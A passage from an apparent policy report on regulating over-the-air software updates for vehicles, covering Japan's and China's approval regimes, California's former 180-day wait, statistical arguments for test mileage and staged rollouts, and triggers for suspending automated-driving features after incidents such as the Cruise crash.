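Japan acted earlier, with a law of May 2019 that created a permission system for "specified modifications". The system began on 23 November 2020. 国土交通省's *自動車の特定改造等の許可制度を本年11月より開始します* (2020) gives the transport ministry's reason, which is that manufacturers could now use wireless connections to change the performance of cars in use, or add functions to them, easily and on a large scale. A companion summary, 国土交通省's *自動車の特定改造等の許可制度について* (2020), adds that the existing vehicle law was not written with such changes in mind, and gives parking assistance and automatic lane changing as examples of functions a company might add.

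Japan requires permission when a software change alters the performance of equipment that the vehicle law regulates, unless the change is minor. The rule applies both to updates sent directly to cars and to software that a company gives to garages or owners for the same purpose, according to 国土交通省's *道路運送車両法関係手数料令等の一部改正及び自動車の特定改造等の許可に関する省令等の制定について* (2020).

Under the ministry's application rules (国土交通省, *自動車の特定改造等の許可実施要領について*, 2020), a change is, broadly, not minor if making it to a new model would require the manufacturer to apply for a new approval or officials to re-examine whether a part meets the safety standards. This test is clearer than many alternatives because manufacturers and officials already apply it to new cars. The lane-changing update in the example would almost certainly need permission, while a new map or menu would not. A repair that only restores the performance the ministry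 originally approved may not need permission either, which matters because the rules describe no fast route for urgent repairs.

Anyone who wants to make the modification can apply, but an applicant other than the manufacturer must prove that the manufacturer consents and show which cars and conditions the consent covers. With that consent, an independent company could in principle offer a new driving function for another company's car.

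The ministry's review has three parts. The first covers the applicant's ability to manage updates and cybersecurity. The requirements for updates are much like those of UN Regulation 156. For example, if an update can install while the car is moving, the applicant must assess whether that is safe. The ministry normally repeats this review every three years. When the system began, the ministry applied this part only to cars with automated driving systems.

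*道路運送車両の保安基準等の一部を改正する省令及び道路運送車両の保安基準の細目を定める告示等の一部を改正する告示について*, from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, describes the country's adoption of Regulation 156 and the related regulation on cybersecurity. Applicants can now submit certificates under both regulations instead of the Japanese certificate, so a European audit can also help a manufacturer in Japan.

The second and third parts apply to each application. The ministry checks that the applicant has an organisation capable of correcting faults that an update causes. The applicant must also sign a promise to collect and analyse reports of such faults and to act quickly if they need correcting. Finally, the updated car must still meet the safety standards. A public testing body, the National Agency for Automobile and Land Transport Technology, does the technical review. The applicant explains to the agency's examiners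 how the update changes the car's equipment and performance, and what in-house tests it has done.

Applicants can use a shorter process for software that officials have already examined. If the ministry has approved a new model, or a particular device, with the same software, the applicant can submit proof of that approval instead of explaining the changes to the car's equipment and performance again. For example, a manufacturer could get the new lane-changing function approved in next year's model, then offer it to owners of older cars. This saves work for applicants and officials, but the compatibility check becomes more important because an older car may have different sensors or brakes.

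After receiving permission, the company must record how the rollout goes, watch for security threats and tell owners how to use any new function. The transport ministry can demand reports, inspect the company's premises, suspend its modifications or revoke its permission. A company whose permission was suspended or revoked for misconduct must explain in any new application what happened and how it will prevent it from happening again.

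Japan's experience with vehicle approvals shows the risk of basing permission for an update mainly on the applicant's own tests. In fiscal 2023 it emerged that some car makers had cheated when applying for approval of new models. The testing body examined the cars concerned and confirmed that all of them met the standards, according to 国土交通省's *中期目標管理法人 中期目標期間評価* (2026). The ministry then introduced checks on production cars, with full operation from fiscal 2026.

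### Evidence on release practice

Japan publishes the number of modifications its testing body reviews. The body reviewed 15 in fiscal 2021, 25 in 2022, 57 in 2023, and 124 in both 2024 and 2025. It counts by vehicle type, so one update that covers three models may be counted three times. Over the five years, it also reviewed companies' ability to manage updates 20 times, between two and six times a year. Modifications are still a small part of its work, since it reviewed 1,748 types of new vehicle in fiscal 2025.

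The permission requirement has clearly not stopped manufacturers from adding functions in Japan, since reviews increased eightfold in three years, but it may have discouraged some. The figures exclude minor updates, and nobody knows how many more applications there would have been under an easier system. The heading of 国土交通省's table mentions failed applications, but the table lists no failures for any year. Perhaps every application passed, or companies withdrew weak ones before a decision, or the ministry left the number out. The ministry doesn't publish waiting times either, so it is impossible to tell how long the review delays updates.

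China's market regulator, SAMR, had received reports of 4,047 updates by the end of 2024, according to *两部门发文 加强智能网联汽车产品准入与召回管理* (李, 2025). These updates covered 486 million vehicles, counting a vehicle again each time it received new software, or an average of about 120,000 per update. Even if all the reports had arrived in a single year, officials would have had to read about 16 each working day. A small team could do that, but testing the software would take far more people.

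李 also reports that manufacturers carried out 19 over-the-air recalls in 2024, covering 4.07 million vehicles, more than three times as many as the year before. They accounted for 8% of China's recalls that year but 36% of the recalled vehicles. The workload is likely to keep growing because more new cars can be updated this way: ResearchInChina counted 14.2 million new passenger cars with over-the-air capability in the first ten months of 2025, or 76% of the market.

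All the figures for filings and recalls predate the February 2025 notice, so they can't show whether it changed anything. *智车研栈OTA* (2026), by the consultancy isengine, found updates for 20 models from eight brands in January 2026, with driving functions accounting for 40% of the changes. Manufacturers were evidently still releasing driving software a year after the notice, but there is no earlier count for comparison, and it is unknown whether they were releasing it less often or testing it for longer first. The Chinese authorities have published no figures for permit refusals or waiting times.

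Complaints from manufacturers might help fill the gap, but public ones are hard to find in either country. CMS, which advises companies, criticised the Chinese notice for leaving practical details unclear, such as which system SAMR's filing platform was and whether a company had to send quarterly reports if nothing had happened. The experts interviewed by 中国汽车报 praised the August draft for addressing specific problems and covering a car's whole life, but they worked for testing organisations, which stand to gain business from stricter testing. The lack of public complaints is weak evidence that manufacturers are content, because they need permits from the officials they would be criticising.

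## How long should an update be tested, and what does waiting cost?

California once came close to making companies wait six months before changing a driverless car's software. The wait was not designed as a test period and never took effect, but the dispute over it shows the problems with setting a requirement in days. California now sets it in miles instead.

### California's six-month wait

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before the public can use its automated driving system. In a draft of 30 September, California DMV (2016) proposed that a company with a permit submit a new application before making any "material change" to an approved vehicle's capabilities or performance. A change was material if it called for a new safety assessment letter to NHTSA under the federal policy published that month. If the vehicle did not need a driver,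 approval could not take effect until at least 180 days after the application, so every material update to a driverless car would have been delayed by at least that long.

A new version in March 2017 kept the 180-day wait but changed the definition of the updates it covered. According to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017), a company would have needed to submit a new application for any update that it had itself determined would materially affect the technology's capability or safety. Such updates to automated cars that still needed a driver would also have required approval, but not the 180-day wait.

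The 180-day wait came from a 2012 state law, Senate Bill 1298, which required the DMV to tell the Legislature whenever a company applied to put driverless vehicles into service. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 145* (2017), lawmakers wanted to stay informed about the technology, and the waiting period was not part of any action or approval by the Legislature, the DMV or the company. The rule required no testing during those six months, so a company could have satisfied it without driving a single mile with the finished software. The lawmakers were probably thinking of a company's first driverless service. The wait applied to software updates only because the DMV wanted a new application for each material change.

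Four free-market groups criticized the wait in April 2017. R Street Institute's *Free-market groups warn California DMV not to derail self-driving cars* (2017) called it the most harmful of the new rules because it would slow the rapid safety updates that were the technology's greatest potential benefit. The groups wanted companies to be free to release an update once they had filed it, unless regulators had a good reason to disallow it. Ian Adams of R Street argued in Capitol Weekly's *Mistakes cloud self-driving vehicle regulations* that every modification would restart the waiting period. He asked whether changing a system's response time by a tenth of a second would count as a material change.

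Adams was right that the definition was nearly circular. He also wrote that it left the crucial questions to the regulator's discretion, but the March draft let the manufacturer make the first judgement. A company facing a six-month wait would have had a strong reason to decide that its updates were immaterial. The rule might therefore have delayed fewer updates than its critics feared, and it would have delayed the most honest companies longest.

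The draft also required manufacturers to certify that, when necessary, they would provide updates by the date a change in traffic law took effect. If a new law took effect within six months and required a material update, a driverless company could not have obeyed both rules.

On 11 October 2017, after comments from manufacturers and others, the California DMV revised its proposed rules in its *Notice of Modification of Proposed Regulations* (2017). The next day the governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 145* (2017), which immediately repealed the 180-day waiting requirement. The Senate had passed the bill by 38 votes to 0. More than 20 organisations, including the Society for the Blind and Fathers Against Drunk Driving, supported it at the Assembly committee, and none had registered opposition.

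The DMV also dropped the phrase "material change". California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) explains that commenters had found it too unclear, so the department listed five changes that it needed to know about. Under California Code of Regulations' *Section 228.10* (2018), a company needed approval before it:

- changed the level of automation
- added a type of road
- added a geographic area
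- raised the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- removed a restriction, such as one on driving in fog.

According to SiliconANGLE's *California set to allow driverless vehicles on its roads starting in 2018* (2017), the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers praised the revision, while the Association of Global Automakers objected that companies would still need a special permit.

The current rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, add two items to the list of changes that need approval: new vehicle models and different days or hours of service. A software update as such is not on the list, so a company needs approval to run its cars an hour later at night but not to rewrite the code that predicts what pedestrians will do. Waymo's August 2025 release, which led to the school-bus recall, would not have needed approval under this list.

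For some updates, the rules now do the opposite of the 2017 draft. If someone other than the manufacturer owns or leases an automated car, the manufacturer must not let it drive itself on public roads until the car has the available updates for safety, traffic law and maps. The requirement covers only updates that the manufacturer has fully validated and released. This probably allows a staged rollout, since the manufacturer decides when an update becomes available to each car.

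For the seven listed changes, California requires the company to submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles on public roads in the conditions the service will cover. The minimum is 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles and 250,000 for heavy lorries. A company seeking its first permit for public service must drive 50,000 miles in each phase of testing, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

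### What a clean record proves

Test periods are better measured in miles than in days because a fault can appear only while a car is running the software. But showing that an event is rare takes a great many miles.

If serious incidents happen independently at an average rate of r per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. By what statisticians call the rule of three, n kilometres with no serious incident therefore give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n.

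By June 2026, cars with FSD Supervised had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without relevant incidents, according to RDW. The rule of three gives an upper limit of one incident per 8 million kilometres. If the system was off for part of that distance, the upper limit on the incident rate is higher.

One incident per 8 million kilometres would be a good result for minor collisions, which are common, but it shows very little about deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or about one per 148 million kilometres. Dutch roads are safer than American ones, so a system could cause deaths at more than 18 times the normal Dutch rate and still have a reasonable chance of producing RDW's clean record. There is no reason to think that FSD Supervised is that dangerous, but 24 million kilometres of driving is too little to rule it out.

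In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the same American figure to calculate that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods besides test driving to establish safety.

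Updates make the problem worse because evidence from the old version may no longer apply. At the pace of its first ten weeks, the Dutch fleet would need about three and a half years to match the American benchmark, but Tesla changed the system after seven months. How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on the change. The new limit on speeding changed little of how the software drives, so most of the earlier kilometres still count. Far fewer would count if a developer retrained the neural network that decides when to brake.

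California's 25,000 miles look small by this standard. Driving them without an incident rules out only incident rates above one per 8,300 miles. Waymo's school-bus fault produced about one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a 25,000-mile test would have had about a 2% chance of producing one. A fleet the size of Waymo's could cover the distance in roughly two hours, while a newcomer with ten cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 25 days. The requirement can't show that the cars crash less often than human drivers do, but it can catch software that fails every few thousand miles, and it makes a company gain some experience of an area before carrying the public there.

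### Tests that look for trouble

Ordinary driving is an inefficient way to find a rare fault because most of it is uneventful. A tester who knows what to look for can stage the difficult situation, such as an encounter with a school bus.

A company can shorten testing by running simulations on many machines at once. The rule of three applies to simulated runs too, so 3,000 runs without a failure imply a failure rate below one in 1,000 for situations like those simulated. In the small lane-keeping study by Bombarda and colleagues, each test took about 16 minutes. At that speed, 3,000 tests would take about 33 days on one machine, or about one day on 33 machines.

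The main limitation of simulation is that its results apply only to conditions like those simulated. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, argue that nobody can fully describe the conditions an automated vehicle will meet, since anything physically possible can happen on a road. Even a defined set of conditions has too many combinations to test them all. Cars will therefore meet some situations before any tester has thought of them. The false braking in FSD Beta began when two chips lost contact after the car had been in sleep mode. A simulator would have missed this fault unless somebody had modelled both the sleep mode and the connection between the chips.

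Simulation is still necessary because there are so many variants. Marko and colleagues expect manufacturers to test the common versions of a car physically and the others virtually. They want to use data from cars on the road to improve the virtual models and help choose test cases. On this view, testing continues after release, and each problem found in the field becomes a test for the next version.

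An authority that wanted to require particular tests would have to decide what counts as passing. Before it published the March 2017 draft, the DMV considered having independent testers check vehicles in a demonstration drive, but it dropped the idea because it could not write pass or fail criteria that all testers would apply in the same way. That is a good reason not to certify a car's driving as a whole after one demonstration. It is a smaller problem for a narrow test, since anyone can see whether a car stays stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out.

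### Staged rollout instead of waiting

Suppose an update contains a fault that appears, on average, once in 10,000 vehicle-days, where a vehicle-day is one car using the software for one day. By the rule of three, testers need about 30,000 vehicle-days to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. That would take 300 days with 100 test cars, or three days with 10,000 customers' cars. The table shows how long fleets of different sizes need for this fault and for one a hundred times rarer.

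| Cars running the update | Fault once in 10,000 vehicle-days | Fault once in 1 million vehicle-days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 days | 82 years |
| 1,000 | 30 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 300 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 30 days |

This is why a staged rollout can replace much of the waiting. A manufacturer with a million cars might send an update to 10,000 of them for three days, then to 100,000 for another three, and then to the rest. In the six days before the full release, it would gather 330,000 vehicle-days of experience, about 18 times the 18,000 it would get from testing 100 cars for six months.

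A staged rollout also limits the damage. If the manufacturer sent the same faulty update to all million cars at once, the fault would appear about 100 times a day. In the first stage it would appear about three times in three days. If the fault only puts an error message on the screen, the benefit of finding it this way far outweighs the harm. If it disables the brakes, three drivers may crash before the company learns of it. Safety-critical code should therefore be tested in other ways before a staged rollout, even if the rollout makes a long wait unnecessary, because customers and the people around them should not be the first to test whether the brakes work.

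These figures hold only if every occurrence of the fault is recorded or reported. If cars do not record it automatically and only one driver in ten reports it, a test needs 300,000 vehicle-days, or a month with 10,000 cars, to have a 95% chance of producing a report. The figures also hold only if the first cars and drivers resemble the rest, and Tesla's early-access group may not. A random sample that included every combination of hardware and several climates would be much better.

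Even a good sample can miss very rare faults. The first report of Volvo's brake fault came after roughly 200,000 vehicle-days. At that rate, a test would have needed about 600,000 vehicle-days, or 60 days with 10,000 cars, for a 95% chance of at least one report.

A few kinds of fault take time to appear, however many cars are tested. Some appear only in snow or during the school term, and others only after a computer has run for several days without a restart. A short minimum test period, such as a full week, would at least cover commuting and weekend driving, but requiring tests in every season would delay each update by a year.

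An authority that wanted to require a minimum amount of testing could therefore set it in vehicle-days for each stage and let the manufacturer choose between more cars and more time. A company with 500 cars would need 60 days to reach 30,000 vehicle-days. That may be too strict, because an update to a small fleet puts fewer people at risk. The requirement might have to rise with the number of cars that will receive the update.

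### The price of delay

More testing usually finds more faults, but people drive without whatever improvement the update contains in the meantime. A simple model with invented numbers shows how to weigh one against the other.

Let T be the number of days a manufacturer tests an update before release, and let b be the number of crashes the update would prevent each day across the fleet. Waiting T days then costs bT crashes. Suppose also that the update, if released at once, would cause 40 crashes through hidden faults before the company corrected them, and that testing steadily removes those faults, halving the remaining danger about every 14 days. The expected number of crashes is then

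H(T) = bT + 40e^(−T/20).

Waiting is worthwhile as long as one more day of testing prevents more crashes than the delay allows. The two are equal when 2e^(−T/20) = b, so the best wait is 20 × ln(2/b) days. If b is 2 or more, the company should release the update immediately.

| Crashes the update prevents per day (b) | Best wait | Crashes with the best wait | Crashes with immediate release | Crashes after 180 days |
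|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 days | 40 | 40 | 360 |
| 1 | 14 days | 34 | 40 | 180 |
| 0.1 | 60 days | 8 | 40 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 106 days | 1.3 | 40 | 1.8 |

The best test period for an update that prevents one crash a day is two weeks. Holding it for six months would lead to 180 crashes instead of 34. For an update that prevents one crash in 100 days, such as a new parking function with a small safety benefit, the best test period is 106 days. Waiting six months would lead to only about half a crash more, but releasing the update at once would be a serious mistake.

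R Street's objection to the California wait is therefore correct for valuable safety updates and weak for most new features. In this model, six months is the ideal wait only if the update prevents about one crash every 11 years. No single period suits both a brake repair and a new parking function, so a minimum period would have to depend on what the update does. Setting it would require an estimate of b. For the repair of a known defect, crash reports and complaints give at least a rough figure. For a new driving feature, even the company may not know whether b is positive.

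Testing faster also reduces crashes in the model. If the company doubled its test fleet, so that the danger halved every seven days, the best wait for the update with b = 1 would still be 14 days, but the expected number of crashes would fall from 34 to 24. A rule that sets only the number of days doesn't take the extra cars into account.

A staged rollout changes the result more. Suppose it lets the company stop a bad update after a tenth of the harm, so that faults cause 4 crashes instead of 40, but delays the update by ten days for the average car. With b = 1, starting the rollout at once would lead to 14 crashes, 10 from delay and 4 from faults. That is less than half the 34 expected after the best wait followed by a release to everyone. With b = 0.01, an immediate staged rollout would lead to about 4 crashes, whereas 60 days of testing followed by the same rollout would lead to about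 1. For an urgent update, stages can largely replace waiting, but a new feature with little safety benefit should have both a test period and a staged rollout.

Real testing will not follow such a smooth curve. Some faults go undetected however long the company tests, as Volvo's might have. The model also assumes that the company tests throughout the wait, which California's draft did not require. If nobody tests, waiting delays the update's benefits without reducing the number of hidden faults.

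Delaying a repair can also keep a driverless fleet off the road. The 2016 draft would have let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if the vehicles were under an open federal recall for their automated driving, so a company could have had its cars parked while a material repair waited out the 180 days. The parked cars would not have crashed, but passengers would have lost rides and the company would have lost income. Whether the delay also led to deaths would depend on how people travelled instead.

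### Security patches and emergencies

A model with a constant b doesn't suit security patches. An unknown security flaw in a car may cause no harm for years, and then b can rise suddenly when attackers find it. They may also be able to attack thousands of cars at once, whereas ordinary faults rarely affect so many at the same time. Almost any waiting period is too long once an attack is under way.

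Staged rollouts are also riskier for security patches. An attacker who obtains the update from one of the first cars can compare it with the old version, find the flaw it fixes and attack cars that haven't been updated yet. Public filings that describe the flaw could help attackers in the same way. Manufacturers still need stages because a faulty patch could disable a whole fleet, but for a serious flaw the stages should last hours, not weeks.

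*Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026) reports that conventional updates to safety-critical control units often require months of renewed testing. Much of that delay comes from the industry's own safety standard, ISO 26262, and would exist even if the law set no waiting period. Testing takes this long partly because a conventional update erases and rewrites a control unit's software, so engineers have to check much more than the few lines they meant to change.

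Researchers from the University of California, Irvine, and the supplier Bosch propose hotpatching, which changes code while the system runs. The manufacturer puts placeholders in the original software. A later patch runs only at a chosen placeholder and only for chosen tasks. It uses time that engineers set aside in advance, so it should not make other tasks miss their deadlines. Engineers can then focus their checks on the affected tasks instead of retesting the whole system. In the prototype, running a patch added less than four microseconds, and the software grew by 6 to 7%.

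In the model's terms, a patch with a limited reach starts with far fewer than 40 potential crashes, so it needs less testing. But the method works only where someone has already put a placeholder, and a patch can run or skip a whole section of code but can't jump into the middle of one. The method suits a small security fix much better than a new version of a driving system. Liu and colleagues leave certification to car makers and suppliers, who would have to certify the complete system, including sensors and mechanical parts.

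Any law with a minimum test period would need an exemption for emergencies, and manufacturers would be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent. The model gives a rough idea of how generous the exemption should be. If a company falsely claims that an update with b = 0.01 prevents one crash a day and releases it after 14 days, there are about 20 crashes instead of 1.3, an extra 19. If an official wrongly rejects a true claim of one crash prevented a day and makes the company wait 106 days, there are 106 crashes instead of 34, an extra 72. With these numbers, the authority should accept claims of urgency unless false ones outnumber true ones by nearly four to one.

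Rules could also discourage companies from falsely claiming that an update is urgent. They could limit an urgent release to the repair, with no new features, and require the company to file its evidence of the danger within a few days. China's recall route already discourages false claims, because a company that uses it must stop producing the defective cars.

Sometimes the company can remove the urgency of a repair. Marko and colleagues argue that when part of an automated vehicle proves unsafe, the car should first enter a fallback state in which it stops using the affected function, or uses it only where that is harmless. Drivers who can manage without automatic lane changes for a month, for example, are in little danger while engineers test the repair. This approach works for optional driving functions but not for basic controls such as brakes.

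### Does easy patching encourage early release?

*Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), by the economists Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang, models a software company's choice between fixing faults before release and patching them afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, so the larger the market, the more reason the company has to release a product earlier, with more faults, and repair it later. Makers of physical goods have less reason to do this because they pay for each repair separately.

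Over-the-air updates move cars some way from the second case towards the first. Suppose a fault would affect 400,000 cars and a dealer visit costs the manufacturer $100 per car, so a recall would cost $40 million. If another month of testing lowered the chance of such a recall by five percentage points, it would save the company $2 million on average. If the fault could be repaired wirelessly for $1 million in total, the same month of testing would save only $50,000 on average. The danger to drivers before the repair is the same either way, but with a wireless repair the company's financial reason to prevent the fault is one-fortieth as large.

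The calculation leaves out the costs of lawsuits, bad publicity and lost sales, which remain even when repairs are wireless. These costs are larger for cars than for office software because a fault in a car is more likely to kill someone. Cheap repairs also have a good effect, since a manufacturer may fix small faults that would not have justified a visit to the dealer. Economic theory alone isn't enough to determine which effect is stronger.

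Recall figures don't settle whether companies now release software too early. Liu and colleagues cite data in which software problems accounted for 46% of American vehicle recalls in 2024, up from about 14% a year earlier. The increase is consistent with early release, but the 46% seems to count vehicles, not separate recalls, so a few very large recalls could have caused most of it. Cars also contain more software every year, and NHTSA has pressed companies to declare recalls for updates that they might once have sent without one. A better test would compare how often a manufacturer's updates needed a correction within, say, 30 days, before and after it could repair cars remotely. Authorities that receive every update in advance, as China's do, could calculate this rate for each company from their own files.

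## Should driving features be switched off automatically after a safety problem?

Some faults will get past any test period and staged rollout, and somebody then has to decide whether the affected feature keeps running until a repair is ready. Usually the manufacturer decides, and in a few places an official can. An automatic rule would instead switch the feature off in every car after a certain number of incidents.

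"Disabling" can also mean two other things. One is locking out a single inattentive driver, as Tesla's Autopilot has done since its 2023 recall. This works only if the car detects the inattention. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reported that NBC News had found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or distracted at the wheel. It also reported that owners defeat the monitoring with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. A lockout also leaves the same software running in every other car.

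A car can also shut down a function after detecting a fault. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to check itself for failures and ask the driver to take over if it finds one. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop. These checks help with a broken sensor, but not with software that works as designed and makes a bad decision.

Switching off a feature affects the whole fleet, including cars that have shown no sign of trouble. Manufacturers already do this voluntarily, as when Volvo Trucks disabled a steering aid in its lorries. Automatic disabling appears to be an informal idea that no bill or draft regulation has proposed. Even the cease-and-desist power that NHTSA discussed in 2016 would have left the decision to officials.

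### The Cruise suspension

The best-known official withdrawal involved Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023 California's utilities commission let Cruise expand to commercial service around the clock. Within days its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The state's DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed too drastic, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

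On the evening of 2 October, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a red light in San Francisco. The Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. It was travelling at about 22 miles per hour, did not brake, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds later at 18.6 miles per hour, having started braking only a quarter of a second before.

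The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved forward about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath. Its lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only her raised leg just before the impact. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a self-check would not have shut the system down.

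By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Staff met NHTSA and the DMV that day and tried to show them a video of the whole crash. Internet problems probably kept the officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no evidence of intent to mislead, but it did not interview the regulators. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency.

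The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave four legal grounds. Two were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The other two concerned unsafe testing. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date, but Cruise could keep testing with a safety driver.

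Cruise then paused its driverless cars in every city where it operated. On 2 November it filed a recall covering 950 driving systems, with new software that would have kept the car still after the collision. In December it announced it would cut 24% of its staff. It never regained permission to run driverless cars in California, and General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service.

An automatic rule might have stopped the fleet sooner, but only with the right trigger. A rule requiring several incidents would not have applied after a single terrible one. A rule triggered by any serious injury could have stopped the fleet the next day, but it would also have done so if the Cruise car had braked and stayed still, leaving the Nissan's driver to blame. Someone had to watch the whole video to distinguish the two cases, and a count of crashes could not have shown that Cruise had left out the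 most important fact.

### Existing powers and their triggers

The rule that applied to Cruise, the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* (2024), allowed immediate suspension of a permit on six grounds. One was an open federal recall of the automated driving technology, though the suspension could cover only the recalled vehicles. The company then had to stop deploying affected cars with the feature enabled until the DMV verified the correction.

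A recall would be a poor automatic trigger for switching off driving features, as Waymo's school-bus case shows. Waymo filed its recall about three weeks after it had corrected every car, so an automatic shutdown would have stopped a fleet that was already repaired. Automatic shutdowns would also give companies a strong reason not to declare recalls. California's rule avoids this because the DMV "may" suspend a permit over a recall but does not have to.

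The testing rule that the DMV cited against Cruise was worded more strictly. It stated that the department "shall immediately suspend or revoke" a permit when public safety requires immediate suspension. The department had to act, but only after an official judged that safety required it.

The California DMV's current rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, were finalised in April 2026 and let the department act at once against an "imminent hazard". A company can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime. These powers cover automated driving systems but not driver assistance, so they would not apply to Tesla's FSD (Supervised). In Texas, too, an official must make a finding first. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Chapter 220* provides for suspending an authorisation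 if the department determines that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a lower threshold. The transport secretary may suspend a vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, if the company has failed to meet a requirement, or if the vehicle can no longer drive itself safely and legally in all the places and conditions its authorisation covers. Suspecting one of these problems is enough for a temporary suspension, provided the transport secretary plans to investigate. The suspension must end when the investigation does, unless the transport secretary needs time to take further action.

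Under Schedule 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the minister normally gives reasons and considers the company's reply before suspending a car's authorisation. In an urgent case, the minister can suspend first and consider the reply afterwards. The company can appeal to a tribunal in either case. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) say that a person could still drive a suspended car if it has controls for a driver, and that the feature "might be deactivated remotely". *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2025) reports that almost none of the Act was in force by August 2025.

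The EU's main vehicle approval law has a safeguard procedure for vehicles that present a serious risk. A national authority evaluates the vehicle and, if it confirms the risk, orders the manufacturer to correct it. If the manufacturer fails to act, or the danger is urgent, the authority can restrict sales or order a recall. It must notify the other EU countries and the European Commission, which can decide whether a disputed measure is justified. UN regulations also let an authority withdraw an approval when vehicles no longer conform to it. Withdrawal mainly affects the sale of new cars and does not by itself switch off any features in cars already on the road.

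Each of these powers depends on someone deciding that a car is unsafe, that a risk is serious or that a suspicion justifies an inquiry, so none is fully automatic. The British threshold would be unworkable without that discretion, because a fleet the size of Waymo's would probably commit at least one traffic infraction every week, and an automatic rule would keep it permanently switched off.

An American settlement came closer to setting a numerical trigger. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 required Cruise to report every 90 days on its safety benchmarks, including any that would require it to shrink its operations. NHTSA had a say in which measurements Cruise reported, but Cruise decided which results would require a reduction. Missing a benchmark would not automatically switch off any cars.

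### Designing a trigger

Suppose a fleet normally has two incidents a month, and a rule switches the feature off in any month with five or more. If incidents happen independently, the chance of exactly k incidents in a month that averages m is

P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!.

With m = 2, the chances of zero to four incidents add up to 94.7%. That leaves a 5.3% chance of five or more, so the rule would switch off a normal fleet about once in 19 months. If a bad update tripled the rate to six a month, the chance of the rule being triggered in a given month would be 71%. With a higher threshold, there are fewer false alarms but more bad updates go undetected.

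| Incidents needed to trip the rule | False alarms at the normal rate | Chance of catching a tripled rate in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | once in 19 months | 71% |
| 6 | once in 5 years | 55% |
| 7 | once in 18 years | 39% |
| 8 | once in 76 years | 26% |

Bad updates are rare, so even one false alarm every 19 months can account for a large share of shutdowns. If the incident rate triples in one month out of 20, about 58% of shutdowns under the five-incident rule would affect a fleet with nothing wrong, compared with about 8% under the eight-incident rule.

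A sensible rule could therefore use both thresholds. Five incidents would oblige an official to review the evidence within a few days, and eight would switch the feature off without waiting for the review. The official would catch many bad updates that the automatic shutdown missed, and a false alarm at five would take up some staff time but leave the feature on.

The threshold also has to grow with the distance driven. If the fleet doubled and each car remained as safe as before, the average would rise to four incidents a month and the five-incident rule would trip in 37% of months. Counting by calendar month is also a slow way to catch a fault like the one in FSD Beta 10.3, which produced complaints overnight. A count of the last 30 days, updated daily, would catch a sudden rise sooner, but the rule would also trip by chance more often.

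### Which incidents count

Companies with automated vehicles reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly. That is about 77 a month, easily enough for statistical analysis. But many of these crashes are weak evidence about the software. In one study of crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022, 58% were rear-end collisions. A rule that counted all rear-end collisions would sometimes penalize a company because other drivers followed its cars too closely. Excluding them all would also be a mistake, because a car that brakes for no reason can cause one.

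Serious injuries are a better measure of harm, but they are too rare for a monthly count. Of the 218 injury crashes reported since 2021, only seven caused serious injuries. That is about one such crash every eight or nine months for the whole industry, so a rule that required five in a month would almost certainly never be triggered.

Warning signs that occur more often would help. California now requires companies to report hard braking during testing, defined as a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second under strong deceleration on faster roads. If a fleet normally brakes hard 200 times a month, a threshold of 245 would give a false alarm in fewer than one month in 500 and would almost always catch a rise to 300. But some hard braking is correct, for example when a child runs into the road, so a rise should prompt a review of the recordings rather than an immediate shutdown of the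 fleet.

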